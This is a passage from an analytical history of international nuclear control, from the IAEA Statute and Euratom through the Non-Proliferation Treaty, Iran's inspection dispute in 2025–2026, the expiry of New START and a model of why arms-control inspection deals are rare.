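Almost nothing came of the proposed fuel bank. Fischer explains that many members of Congress preferred to supply partner countries directly, because they could then choose the recipients and keep American material away from the Soviet Union and its allies. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Uranium had also become plentiful, and nuclear power could not yet compete on price. The IAEA did not hold a fuel reserve until 2019, when it opened a modest store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supplies fail. The original plan let each government decide how much to deposit, and they deposited very little, so none had to invoke sovereignty to defeat the bank.

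### India's objections and the right to inspect

A state that joins the IAEA has to do little beyond paying its share of the budget. It has to accept safeguards (the Agency's accounting and inspection of nuclear material) only if it takes Agency help or asks for safeguards on some other arrangement. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada made their own fissionable material and did not expect to need help, so the inspection rules would mostly bind other countries. The leading nuclear states also secured, in effect, permanent seats on the 23-member Board of Governors, which runs the Agency. An amendment to give Africa and the Middle East more seats failed in a 26–26 tie.

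India led the opposition to safeguards. It wanted each project agreement to specify its own safeguards, which might be weaker than those in the Statute, and it wanted inspectors to leave natural uranium out of their accounts. It also objected that the draft gave the Agency an almost unrestricted right to dispose of the plutonium that reactors produced. The Indian delegation argued that the Board might one day withhold plutonium for political or commercial reasons, which would give it permanent power over other countries' economies. The Americans replied that plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time, so stocks suitable for bombs would build up in many parts of the world.

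The Indian delegation also pointed out that a country with both a civil and a military programme could put Agency uranium into its power stations and so free its own uranium for bombs. India suggested refusing help to any state with a military programme. The Soviet Union had asked a year earlier for inspectors in the recipient countries, but its delegate, Georgy Zarubin, now said that the inspection terms violated those countries' sovereignty. He said that safeguards would mean something only if they also covered the suppliers, under a general ban on nuclear weapons.

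Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates. Under the eventual compromise, states still had to account for natural uranium. A state could keep, under safeguards, as much plutonium as it could use for research or in reactors that it had or was building. It had to deposit the rest with the Agency, which had to return it promptly once the state had a peaceful use for it. The conference then approved the Statute unanimously.

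India's acceptance of the amended text suggests that its economic complaint was sincere, though India also had other interests. It was planning CIRUS, a natural-uranium reactor that Canada supplied under a bilateral agreement that did not require IAEA inspection. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its 1974 nuclear test. Whatever Indian officials intended in 1956, looser rules would also have made it easier to keep a military option open.

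Where safeguards apply, Article XII gives inspectors strong powers. The Agency can examine a reactor's design, demand operating records and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. The Agency must consult the state about which inspectors it sends. Switzerland won an amendment that lets the state's officials accompany the inspectors, as long as this doesn't delay the inspectors.

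Bechhoefer and Stein called these powers "truly unprecedented" and noted that the access clause caused little controversy. One reason may be that countries with American fuel had already promised American inspectors much the same access, and some might have preferred international inspectors. Article XII also applies only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement", a limit that Fischer credits to India.

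Article III.D requires the Agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". The clause protects a reluctant government less than it seems to, because it is subject to the Statute and to any agreement the state has made with the Agency. A government can cite it to keep inspectors out of a plant that no agreement covers, but not out of one it has agreed to open to them.

If inspectors report a violation and the Board confirms it, the Board informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can stop assistance and demand the material back, but it cannot take the material from an unwilling state. Sanctions or force would need approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept the veto that Baruch had tried to remove. A member may leave the Agency after five years, though its obligations under existing project agreements continue.

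The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. The IAEA's early history supports her observation, since the agency did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

### Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, took more authority from its members. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed its treaty in March 1957, and it began work in January 1958. Article 86, still in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), makes special fissile materials (plutonium and enriched uranium) "the property of the Community". On paper, this comes close to the international ownership that the Soviet Union rejected in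 1946.

Article 87 greatly limits the effect of Community ownership under Article 86. Anyone who has properly acquired the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to inspection, safety rules and a Community agency's option to buy. An electricity company could therefore use Community-owned fuel in its own reactor much as if the company owned the fuel. The mines and power stations stayed in national or private ownership.

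Inspection was the larger concession. Euratom's inspectors received rights of access in almost the same words as the IAEA's, but every member state had to admit them, whether or not it took aid. If an operator refused, Euratom's executive, the Commission, could seek an order from the Community's Court of Justice. The Commission could also punish a company by placing the company under outside administration for up to four months or withdrawing its nuclear material.

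These inspectors check that users keep to their declared purpose, but they do not enforce a ban on weapons. Under Article 84 of the consolidated version, safeguards may not extend to material undergoing special processing for defence, or to the finished military product in a military establishment. While French plutonium is in the civil fuel cycle, for example, the Community owns it and inspectors account for it. Once a weapons plant begins to process it for a bomb, the inspectors must stop following it. The Community's ownership also ends, because Article 86 covers only material subject to safeguards.

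This exemption was the main reason France could accept Euratom. Jean Monnet, the French official behind much of early European integration, had wanted the members to renounce nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Guy Mollet at first leaned the same way, but the armed forces and many deputies objected. In July 1956 he assured the National Assembly that Euratom would not stop France from building a bomb. Euratom would also put West Germany's nuclear industry under inspection, and France, which had the most advanced nuclear programme of the six, could hope for money and orders from its partners. The Assembly approved the treaty in July 1957, along with the Common Market treaty. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

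### The European Defence Community

In 1954, however, French deputies had rejected a plan to merge their army into a European one, even though France had proposed it. In September 1950, three months after the Korean War began, the United States asked its allies to accept West German troops for the defence of Western Europe. Many people in France, which Germany had occupied until 1944, dreaded a new German army. Prime Minister René Pleven responded in October by proposing a European army under a European defence minister. It would include German soldiers in the smallest possible units, and West Germany would have no army or general staff of its own.

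The six countries that later formed Euratom signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. By then West Germany had won formal equality and the right to contribute whole divisions. The treaty described the Community as supranational, with common institutions, armed forces and budget. Members could keep national forces for overseas territories, policing and a few other tasks. Their remaining troops would wear a common uniform and serve in divisions of a single nationality, grouped into multinational army corps.

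A nine-person Commissariat that could take no instructions from governments would have run this army. It would have organised recruitment and training, drafted the budget and placed equipment contracts. Member states would also have needed its licence to make, import or export weapons, a rule that worried those in France who wanted an atomic bomb.

The governments would have kept some control. A Council of national ministers would have had to agree unanimously on the total budget and each country's contribution. In wartime the army would have come under the supreme commander of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), an American general. But the treaty was to last fifty years, with no right to withdraw.

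In France the treaty divided nearly every party except the Communists, who opposed it, and the Christian Democrats, who mostly supported it. Its defenders argued that West Germany would rearm anyway, and that a common army was the safest way for it to do so. They also pointed out that all West German troops would serve under the Commissariat, while France could keep national forces for its empire.

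Opponents made the self-government objection plainly, saying that a nation that could not command its own army was no longer independent. General de Gaulle attacked the treaty on these grounds, and Marshal Juin, France's most senior soldier, also spoke against it. Deputies also feared that France's war in Indochina would drain the French share of the European army and leave the Germans as its strongest part. Britain, which might have balanced the Germans, supported the plan but refused to join.

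Successive French governments put off the vote for two years, during which Stalin died and the Korean War ended. In December 1953 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned that if the treaty failed, the United States would be forced into an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy. Many French people resented the warning. West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg ratified the treaty, while Italy waited for France to decide.

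In August 1954 the new French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, asked the other five governments to let any member block the Commissariat's decisions for the first eight years. He also asked them to integrate only the troops stationed in the forward zone, mostly in West Germany. They refused, partly because their parliaments had already approved the original text and partly because the changes would again have put West Germany in an inferior position. He then brought the treaty to the Assembly without recommending it. On 30 August opponents carried a procedural motion, by 319 votes to 264, that ended the debate before the deputies could vote on the treaty itself.

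Later events came close to testing which term had been the obstacle. In October 1954 the Western governments agreed that West Germany would join NATO with its own army. West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the Continent. On 30 December the French Assembly accepted West German rearmament on these terms by 287 votes to 260. Four months earlier it had rejected a European army that was meant to prevent a German one.

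This is good evidence that the supranational army was a real obstacle, not just a pretext for keeping West Germany disarmed. It isn't conclusive, because the British troops were a new inducement and the allies had put France under heavy pressure. The two majorities also contained different people. Many Christian Democrats who had wanted the European army refused to support its replacement, while some Gaullists who had helped defeat the plan for the army voted for the replacement.

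### The Multilateral Force

From 1960 American officials promoted a similar idea for nuclear missiles. They wanted to give their allies, above all West Germany, a share in nuclear weapons without encouraging them to build their own. By 1963 they proposed a Multilateral Force of 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles. The participating countries would own the ships and missiles jointly, and each crew would include sailors from several countries so that no government could seize a ship for itself.

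The governments could not agree on who would decide to fire the missiles. If every owner had held a veto, the most cautious one could have stopped a launch, and the Soviet Union might have doubted that the missiles would ever be used. A majority vote would have let other countries fire American warheads against the wishes of the United States, which Congress would not have accepted. With an American veto, the Europeans would have paid for missiles they could not fire without American consent. The United States kept its veto and hinted that it might reconsider if Europe united politically.

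On those terms, the Force would have increased the number of people who could prevent a launch without letting anyone new order one alone. De Gaulle refused to take part and continued with a French arsenal. Britain proposed a different force with a larger role for national contingents, and the Soviet Union protested against any West German share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing his allies at the end of 1964, and the plan faded during 1965.

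### Civil material and the command of force

The schemes compare as follows, in rough order of how much decision-making power they would have moved outside the state.

| Scheme | What it placed under outside authority | What states kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspection of projects that receive its help, and a fuel bank | The choice to take no help and to deposit no fuel | In force from 1957, with the bank almost unused |
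| Euratom | Ownership of civil fissile material, and compulsory inspection | Use of the material, and all material in weapons work | In force from 1958 |
| Multilateral Force | Joint ownership of ships and missiles | The American veto on firing, and existing national arsenals | Abandoned around 1965 |
| European Defence Community | Most of the members' armies in Europe, and the licensing of arms production | Overseas forces, police and a veto on the budget | Defeated in 1954 |

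The cases in the table only partly support the explanation that states will share civil nuclear material but keep command of force. It fits France well, as well as the American refusal to give up the firing veto. But states shared less on the civil side than it implies. Euratom's members gave the Community legal title to nuclear material but few of an owner's powers, and the nuclear states put almost nothing into the IAEA's bank.

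NATO is the hardest case for this explanation. From 1951 its members placed forces under an integrated command, with an American supreme commander in Europe and a staff from many countries. The commander planned the defence of Western Europe and was to direct the assigned forces in war. Some air defence units served under him even in peacetime. West Germany went furthest, assigning nearly all its combat forces to NATO and having no national staff able to run a campaign by itself.

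These governments did put forces under NATO command, but on terms they could reverse. The North Atlantic Treaty obliges each member, if another is attacked, to take "such action as it deems necessary", so every government still decides whether to fight. Each also raised, paid and promoted its own troops, and could withdraw them. France withdrew its Mediterranean fleet from NATO's wartime command in 1959 and left the integrated command in 1966. Britain agreed in 1962 to assign its future Polaris submarines to NATO, except where it decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

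Four parliaments ratified the European Defence Community without a right to take their troops back, so the lack of that right does not fully explain the treaty's defeat. West Germany had no army to lose, and the treaty offered it an army and an end to the occupation. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had armies, but none could have defended itself alone against the Soviet Union. France, whose deputies rejected the treaty, had an empire to hold and could still hope to build its own nuclear bomb.

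## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the complaint of inequality, 1968 to 2026

In the mid-1960s, a state that built its own reactors without the IAEA's help could still refuse all inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but they could agree on a text only after Washington dropped the Multilateral Force. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, including North Korea, which says it has withdrawn. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined.

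### The bargain

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other state must promise not to have nuclear weapons to join.

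Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire them. Article III requires these members, but not the five, to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five have since volunteered some civil plants for inspection, on terms that let them withdraw material from safeguards.

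In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination", as long as its use conforms with Articles I and II. Members able to share equipment and knowledge are supposed to do so. The article does not mention enrichment, the process that makes both reactor fuel and bomb material, and governments have argued ever since about whether the right includes it.

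Article VI contains the other half of the exchange. Every party undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and names no one to judge whether the negotiations are serious. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that the duty includes bringing the disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but its advisory opinions do not bind states.

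The members without nuclear weapons cannot change these terms by outvoting the others, because an amendment needs a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Those without weapons once had some leverage because the treaty was to run for 25 years before a conference decided its future, and they could threaten to let it lapse. In May 1995 that conference extended the treaty indefinitely, so they can no longer make that threat.

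Article X gives each party the right, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A withdrawing party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are.

### India's refusal

India took part in the negotiations, having co-sponsored a 1965 General Assembly resolution that called for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It wanted all states to stop producing bomb material, after which the nuclear powers would begin to reduce their stocks. The American and Soviet drafts instead required non-nuclear states to accept immediate duties and inspections, and nuclear states to negotiate. Indian diplomats objected that the drafts dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries while letting existing arsenals grow.

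India was also worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. That test came before the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty recognized China, but not India, as one of the five nuclear-weapon states. India asked the nuclear powers for protection against nuclear attack. They offered a Security Council resolution promising assistance, but a veto could have blocked that assistance.

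India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in May 1998. Later that year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the nuclear powers could not treat their own deterrents as legitimate and India's as a danger.

It is hard to tell how far India's objection to inequality drove its nuclear policy. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed that all states eliminate nuclear weapons in stages by 2010, and that countries capable of building them promise not to. The nuclear powers did not accept, so nobody learned whether India would have kept its promise, and according to later Indian accounts Gandhi approved work on a usable weapon soon afterwards. Better evidence comes from 2008, when the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying states with unsafeguarded plants. India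 then accepted inspection on terms close to those of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty, opening its civil reactors to the IAEA and keeping its military ones closed.

Defenders of the treaty generally concede that it is unequal, but argue that a government should compare it with having no treaty, because the superpowers would have their arsenals either way. Suppose two neighbours without bombs would both rather stay that way, but each fears that the other is building one. A mutual promise won't remove that fear, but if IAEA inspectors account for the uranium in both countries, each will have some warning if the other moves to build a bomb, and both can avoid the cost of an arms race. The treaty is worth having for these two states even if no superpower ever disarms.

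President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, according to Stockholm research institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty is only part of the reason. Many members did not want a bomb, others relied on American protection, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons work in the 1970s largely because the United States pressed them to. But states that held back for such reasons still needed a way to assure their neighbours that they would not build a bomb, and the treaty gave them one. This argument does not hold for India, whose most dangerous neighbour, China, was one of the five states the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

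### South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

South Africa had built six bombs in secret by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians add that white leaders did not want a black majority government to inherit the weapons. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed its former arsenal in 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked the records of how much enriched uranium it had made. The treaty gave South Africa a recognised way to prove it had disarmed, though it did not cause the decision to do so.

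Argentina and Brazil had both rejected the NPT as discriminatory and built enrichment plants that no outsider inspected. After civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, the new presidents began inviting each other to the sensitive sites. In July 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. An agreement that December brought in the IAEA, which takes part in joint inspections and draws its own conclusions from them.

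The agreement between Argentina and Brazil required almost what the NPT would have, since it put all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards. But each state had the same duties as the rival it cared about, and its own officials did much of the checking. That suggests the complaint of inequality had been sincere, though civilian rule, debt and the wish to import technology were also reasons the two states accepted safeguards. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, by which time the treaty required little they had not already accepted.

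### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had been a party to the treaty since 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and accounted for the reactor fuel. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors to whom the Security Council had given much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the regular inspectors did not enter.

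IAEA inspectors had been checking that Iraq's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. They could account for every kilogram Iraq had listed and still miss a factory it had left out. The IAEA could in principle demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information to justify one and had never demanded one at an undeclared site.

In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to adopt. A state that adopts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and on related research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places other than the declared plants, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for other buildings at a site they are already inspecting. They can also take swabs, since enrichment leaves traces that are hard to clean away. The state may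 shield commercial and other sensitive details as long as inspectors can still find out what they came to check.

More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but Brazil and Egypt have not. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil rejected any additional restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also had secrets to protect. In 2004 it put panels around its centrifuges, and the IAEA worked out a way to account for the uranium without seeing the machines in full. Egypt refuses to take on more duties while Israel stays outside the treaty. Both governments are using one of the few forms of pressure left to them after the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995. As a result, their neighbours have less assurance that they are not hiding nuclear plants.

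### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, the government refused, saying the sites were military. On 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

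That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day. It claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. As reasons for leaving, it cited American hostility and what it called the IAEA's bias.

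Other governments doubted that a country could revive a withdrawal notice after ten years, but they never decided whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty. Chairs of later NPT meetings avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate out of sight. The Security Council took no action on the withdrawal in 2003 and imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

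Article X lets a withdrawing state decide for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. Even full notice of North Korea's withdrawal would have given other members only three months to react, and North Korea had already had years as a member to acquire plutonium and expertise. This is close to the breakout that the security objection describes. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing, and encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to demand their equipment back. States that regard withdrawal as part of their sovereignty resisted proposals to make it harder. Their objection is reasonable, since some governments might not have joined a treaty with no exit.

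### Proposals for shared fuel supply

A state that wants to shorten the path to a bomb without leaving the treaty can build an enrichment plant and declare it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that fissions easily. Reactor fuel usually needs 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb about 90 per cent. Most of the effort goes into the early stages, when there is the most other material to remove. By the standard measure of separation work, and assuming the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, uranium enriched to 5 per cent has already had about 70 per cent of the work needed for bomb-grade material, and uranium enriched to 60 per cent has had more than 97 per cent.

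In 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, suggested confining enrichment to plants under multinational control. The following year President George W. Bush proposed that exporters refuse enrichment equipment to any state without a working full-scale plant. Other plans, including a Russian reserve and an IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan, offered guaranteed fuel. For a country with a few reactors, buying fuel was already cheaper than making it, so most governments would have lost little economically.

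Many of them still objected. Bush's rule would have added a second division to the treaty, between states that may enrich and states that may only buy fuel. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had given up the option of a bomb and did not want to give up an industry too. Countries with uranium deposits hoped to sell fuel instead of ore. Importers also feared that suppliers would stop deliveries for political reasons, the complaint India had made about plutonium in 1956. The IAEA's Board approved the fuel bank in 2010 and specified that members could use it without renouncing enrichment. The bank addresses the fear of a cut-off but does not reduce the danger of national enrichment plants.

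Iran makes the same case from experience. It bought a stake in a French-based enrichment consortium in the 1970s but, after the 1979 revolution and a long dispute over money, received no uranium from it. In 2005 it turned down a Russian offer to enrich uranium on Russian soil. In talks with the United States in February 2026, it was still resisting demands to stop enriching at home or hand over its stockpile, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

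### Iran and the inspectors, 2025 to 2026

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The assessment behind that finding contained clear evidence of violations but none of a current weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June.

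The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, records that inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left Iran for safety reasons by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November, after the Board passed a resolution critical of Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the inspectors stopped work a second time. Between then and the report they visited only the Bushehr power station, at the start of June. By that time they had been unable to check Iran's declared enriched uranium for almost a year.

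The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the first attacks came. That stock could contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the Agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. If Iran enriched the stock further, it could supply about ten bombs. The Agency no longer knows where the uranium is or how much is left. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. Inspectors asked to go in, and Iran answered that the site had come under illegal attack.

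In September, Iran's ambassador to the Agency argued that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He said that no country could open facilities while military operations and threats continued, and that the Agency itself had withdrawn for safety reasons. He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances. He blamed the attackers for the loss of knowledge about the uranium, and pointed out that the Agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram".

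His argument is strongest for the bombed sites. An inspector cannot safely enter a damaged tunnel that may be hit again, and an attacker could learn from the inspection report which strikes had failed. Soviet officials had a similar fear in 1946, when some Americans were talking of preventive war. Article 61 also allows a state to suspend a duty that is temporarily impossible to perform, unless the state's own breach made it impossible.

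The argument is much weaker elsewhere. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the strikes of June 2025 did not touch, and a written report on the uranium requires no visit. The Agency doesn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan, and it offered to examine the plant's design information in Tehran instead. Iran's dispute over undeclared sites and its refusal to supply early designs of new plants both began before the bombing. The suspension law of July 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Iran suspended nothing. Article 62 is hard to satisfy, and the International Court of Justice applied it narrowly in a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube.

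Najafi's point about diversion answers only part of the charge. Failing to declare material is a breach even if nobody proves that it went into a weapon. The IAEA says only that it cannot rule out diversion, not that diversion happened.

The Board could have reported Iran to the Security Council in June 2025. It waited more than a year to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. The four governments argued that the IAEA's Statute makes reporting compulsory once the Board has found a breach. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

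The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that new Security Council punishment of Iran was unlikely because Russia and China could veto it. The Council was already divided over its older sanctions. Western governments say these returned in September 2025, when a resolution to prevent their return failed by 4 votes to 9. Iran, Russia and China regard them as no longer in force. They rely on a termination clause, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), that ended the whole arrangement ten years after the 2015 deal was adopted. Meanwhile, two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the NPT, had bombed plants that were under safeguards, which other governments will have noticed as they consider how much to show inspectors.

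The IAEA had softened its approach by 13 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency had proposed gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return. Inspectors had been back to Bushehr in September. But Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

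### The 2026 Review Conference

Parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it, and they adopt conclusions by consensus. The conference in New York in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to adopt none. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the final draft because he could see it would fail. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

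Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees the same pattern as in 2015 and 2022, a deadlock over one regional issue. That describes how the meeting ended, but Viet said there had been difficulties in more than one section. The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators had removed or weakened to try to reach agreement. They removed criticism of larger and more modern arsenals, a call for the United States and Russia to replace their expired arms treaty, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Even a successful conference would therefore have left out most of what the majority without nuclear weapons wanted from Article VI. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that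 others would keep their side of the treaty regardless.

### The expiry of New START

About 185 states have promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and nearly all have agreed to let inspectors check. None of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes has placed a warhead under an outside body's control. The world's stock fell from around 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 12,241 in January 2025, but the owners decided on the cuts themselves. Washington and Moscow made the largest cuts, partly through treaties that either could leave.

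New START, the last of these, came into force in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and inspected each other's bases, according to NPR's *The U.S. and Russia have no limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). Russia suspended its part in the inspections after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

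President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump called the treaty badly negotiated, said that it was "being grossly violated", and asked for a new one. His government wanted China included. According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, China refused because it has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have about 4,000 each. A freeze would hold China to less than a sixth of either rival's stock. China says the two larger powers must make deep cuts first, much as Gromyko wanted the Americans to scrap their bombs before anything else. Although China is one of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, it makes the complaint of inequality against Russia and the United States.

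By August there was still no dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but agreeing on that need does not limit any country's warheads.

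## Foreign inspectors on national soil, 1987 to 2001

For about forty years after the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union kept foreign inspectors out of its missile plants and bases, saying they would be spies. In 1987 it agreed to let them in. Over the next decade, governments agreed on inspection rules for missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and tried to write some for biological weapons. American officials began raising the same objection to inspectors almost as soon as Soviet ones seemed likely to come to the United States.

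### Transparency and security

Fearon's puzzle about war applies to arms races too, since both sides would save money by agreeing on a limit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree on one because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a government can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

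In their model, state B can try to build a new weapon and state A wants to prevent it. An attempt costs B *k* and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, A still notices it with probability τ. Under a deal, A makes concessions for as long as it sees no cheating. B can then be trusted not to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here *S* is what the deal saves the two sides together, *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and δ is the weight given to the next period. The left side is the largest reward A could take away, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating, minus the cost.

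The better A can see, the easier this condition is to meet. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that meets it the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites may be enough to reach that level. If they are not, B has to admit inspectors, who may also improve A's chances in a war. Above some higher value of τ, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. That upper limit is the security requirement, and no deal is possible if it is below the transparency requirement.

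In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A would know at once that B had started to arm, and would be no worse placed to respond than without a deal. This assumes that A does respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If so, even perfect inspection might not deter cheating.

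An invented example shows how much depends on protecting secrets. Suppose a treaty saves a state 10. Let *t* be transparency, from 0 for no inspection to 1 for complete inspection, on both sides. Undetected cheating by the rival costs the state 30(1 − *t*), and the disclosure of its own secrets costs 20*t*. Its net gain is

10 − 30(1 − *t*) − 20*t* = 10*t* − 20,

which is negative for every possible *t*. Even complete inspection leaves the state 10 worse off than no treaty. Now suppose that inspectors adopt procedures that shield unrelated secrets, so that disclosure costs only 5*t*. The net gain becomes 25*t* − 20, and the treaty pays at any *t* above 0.8. The rival is no more trustworthy than before. Half-measures would not have been enough, since a disclosure cost of 10*t* would let the state break even only at *t* = 1.

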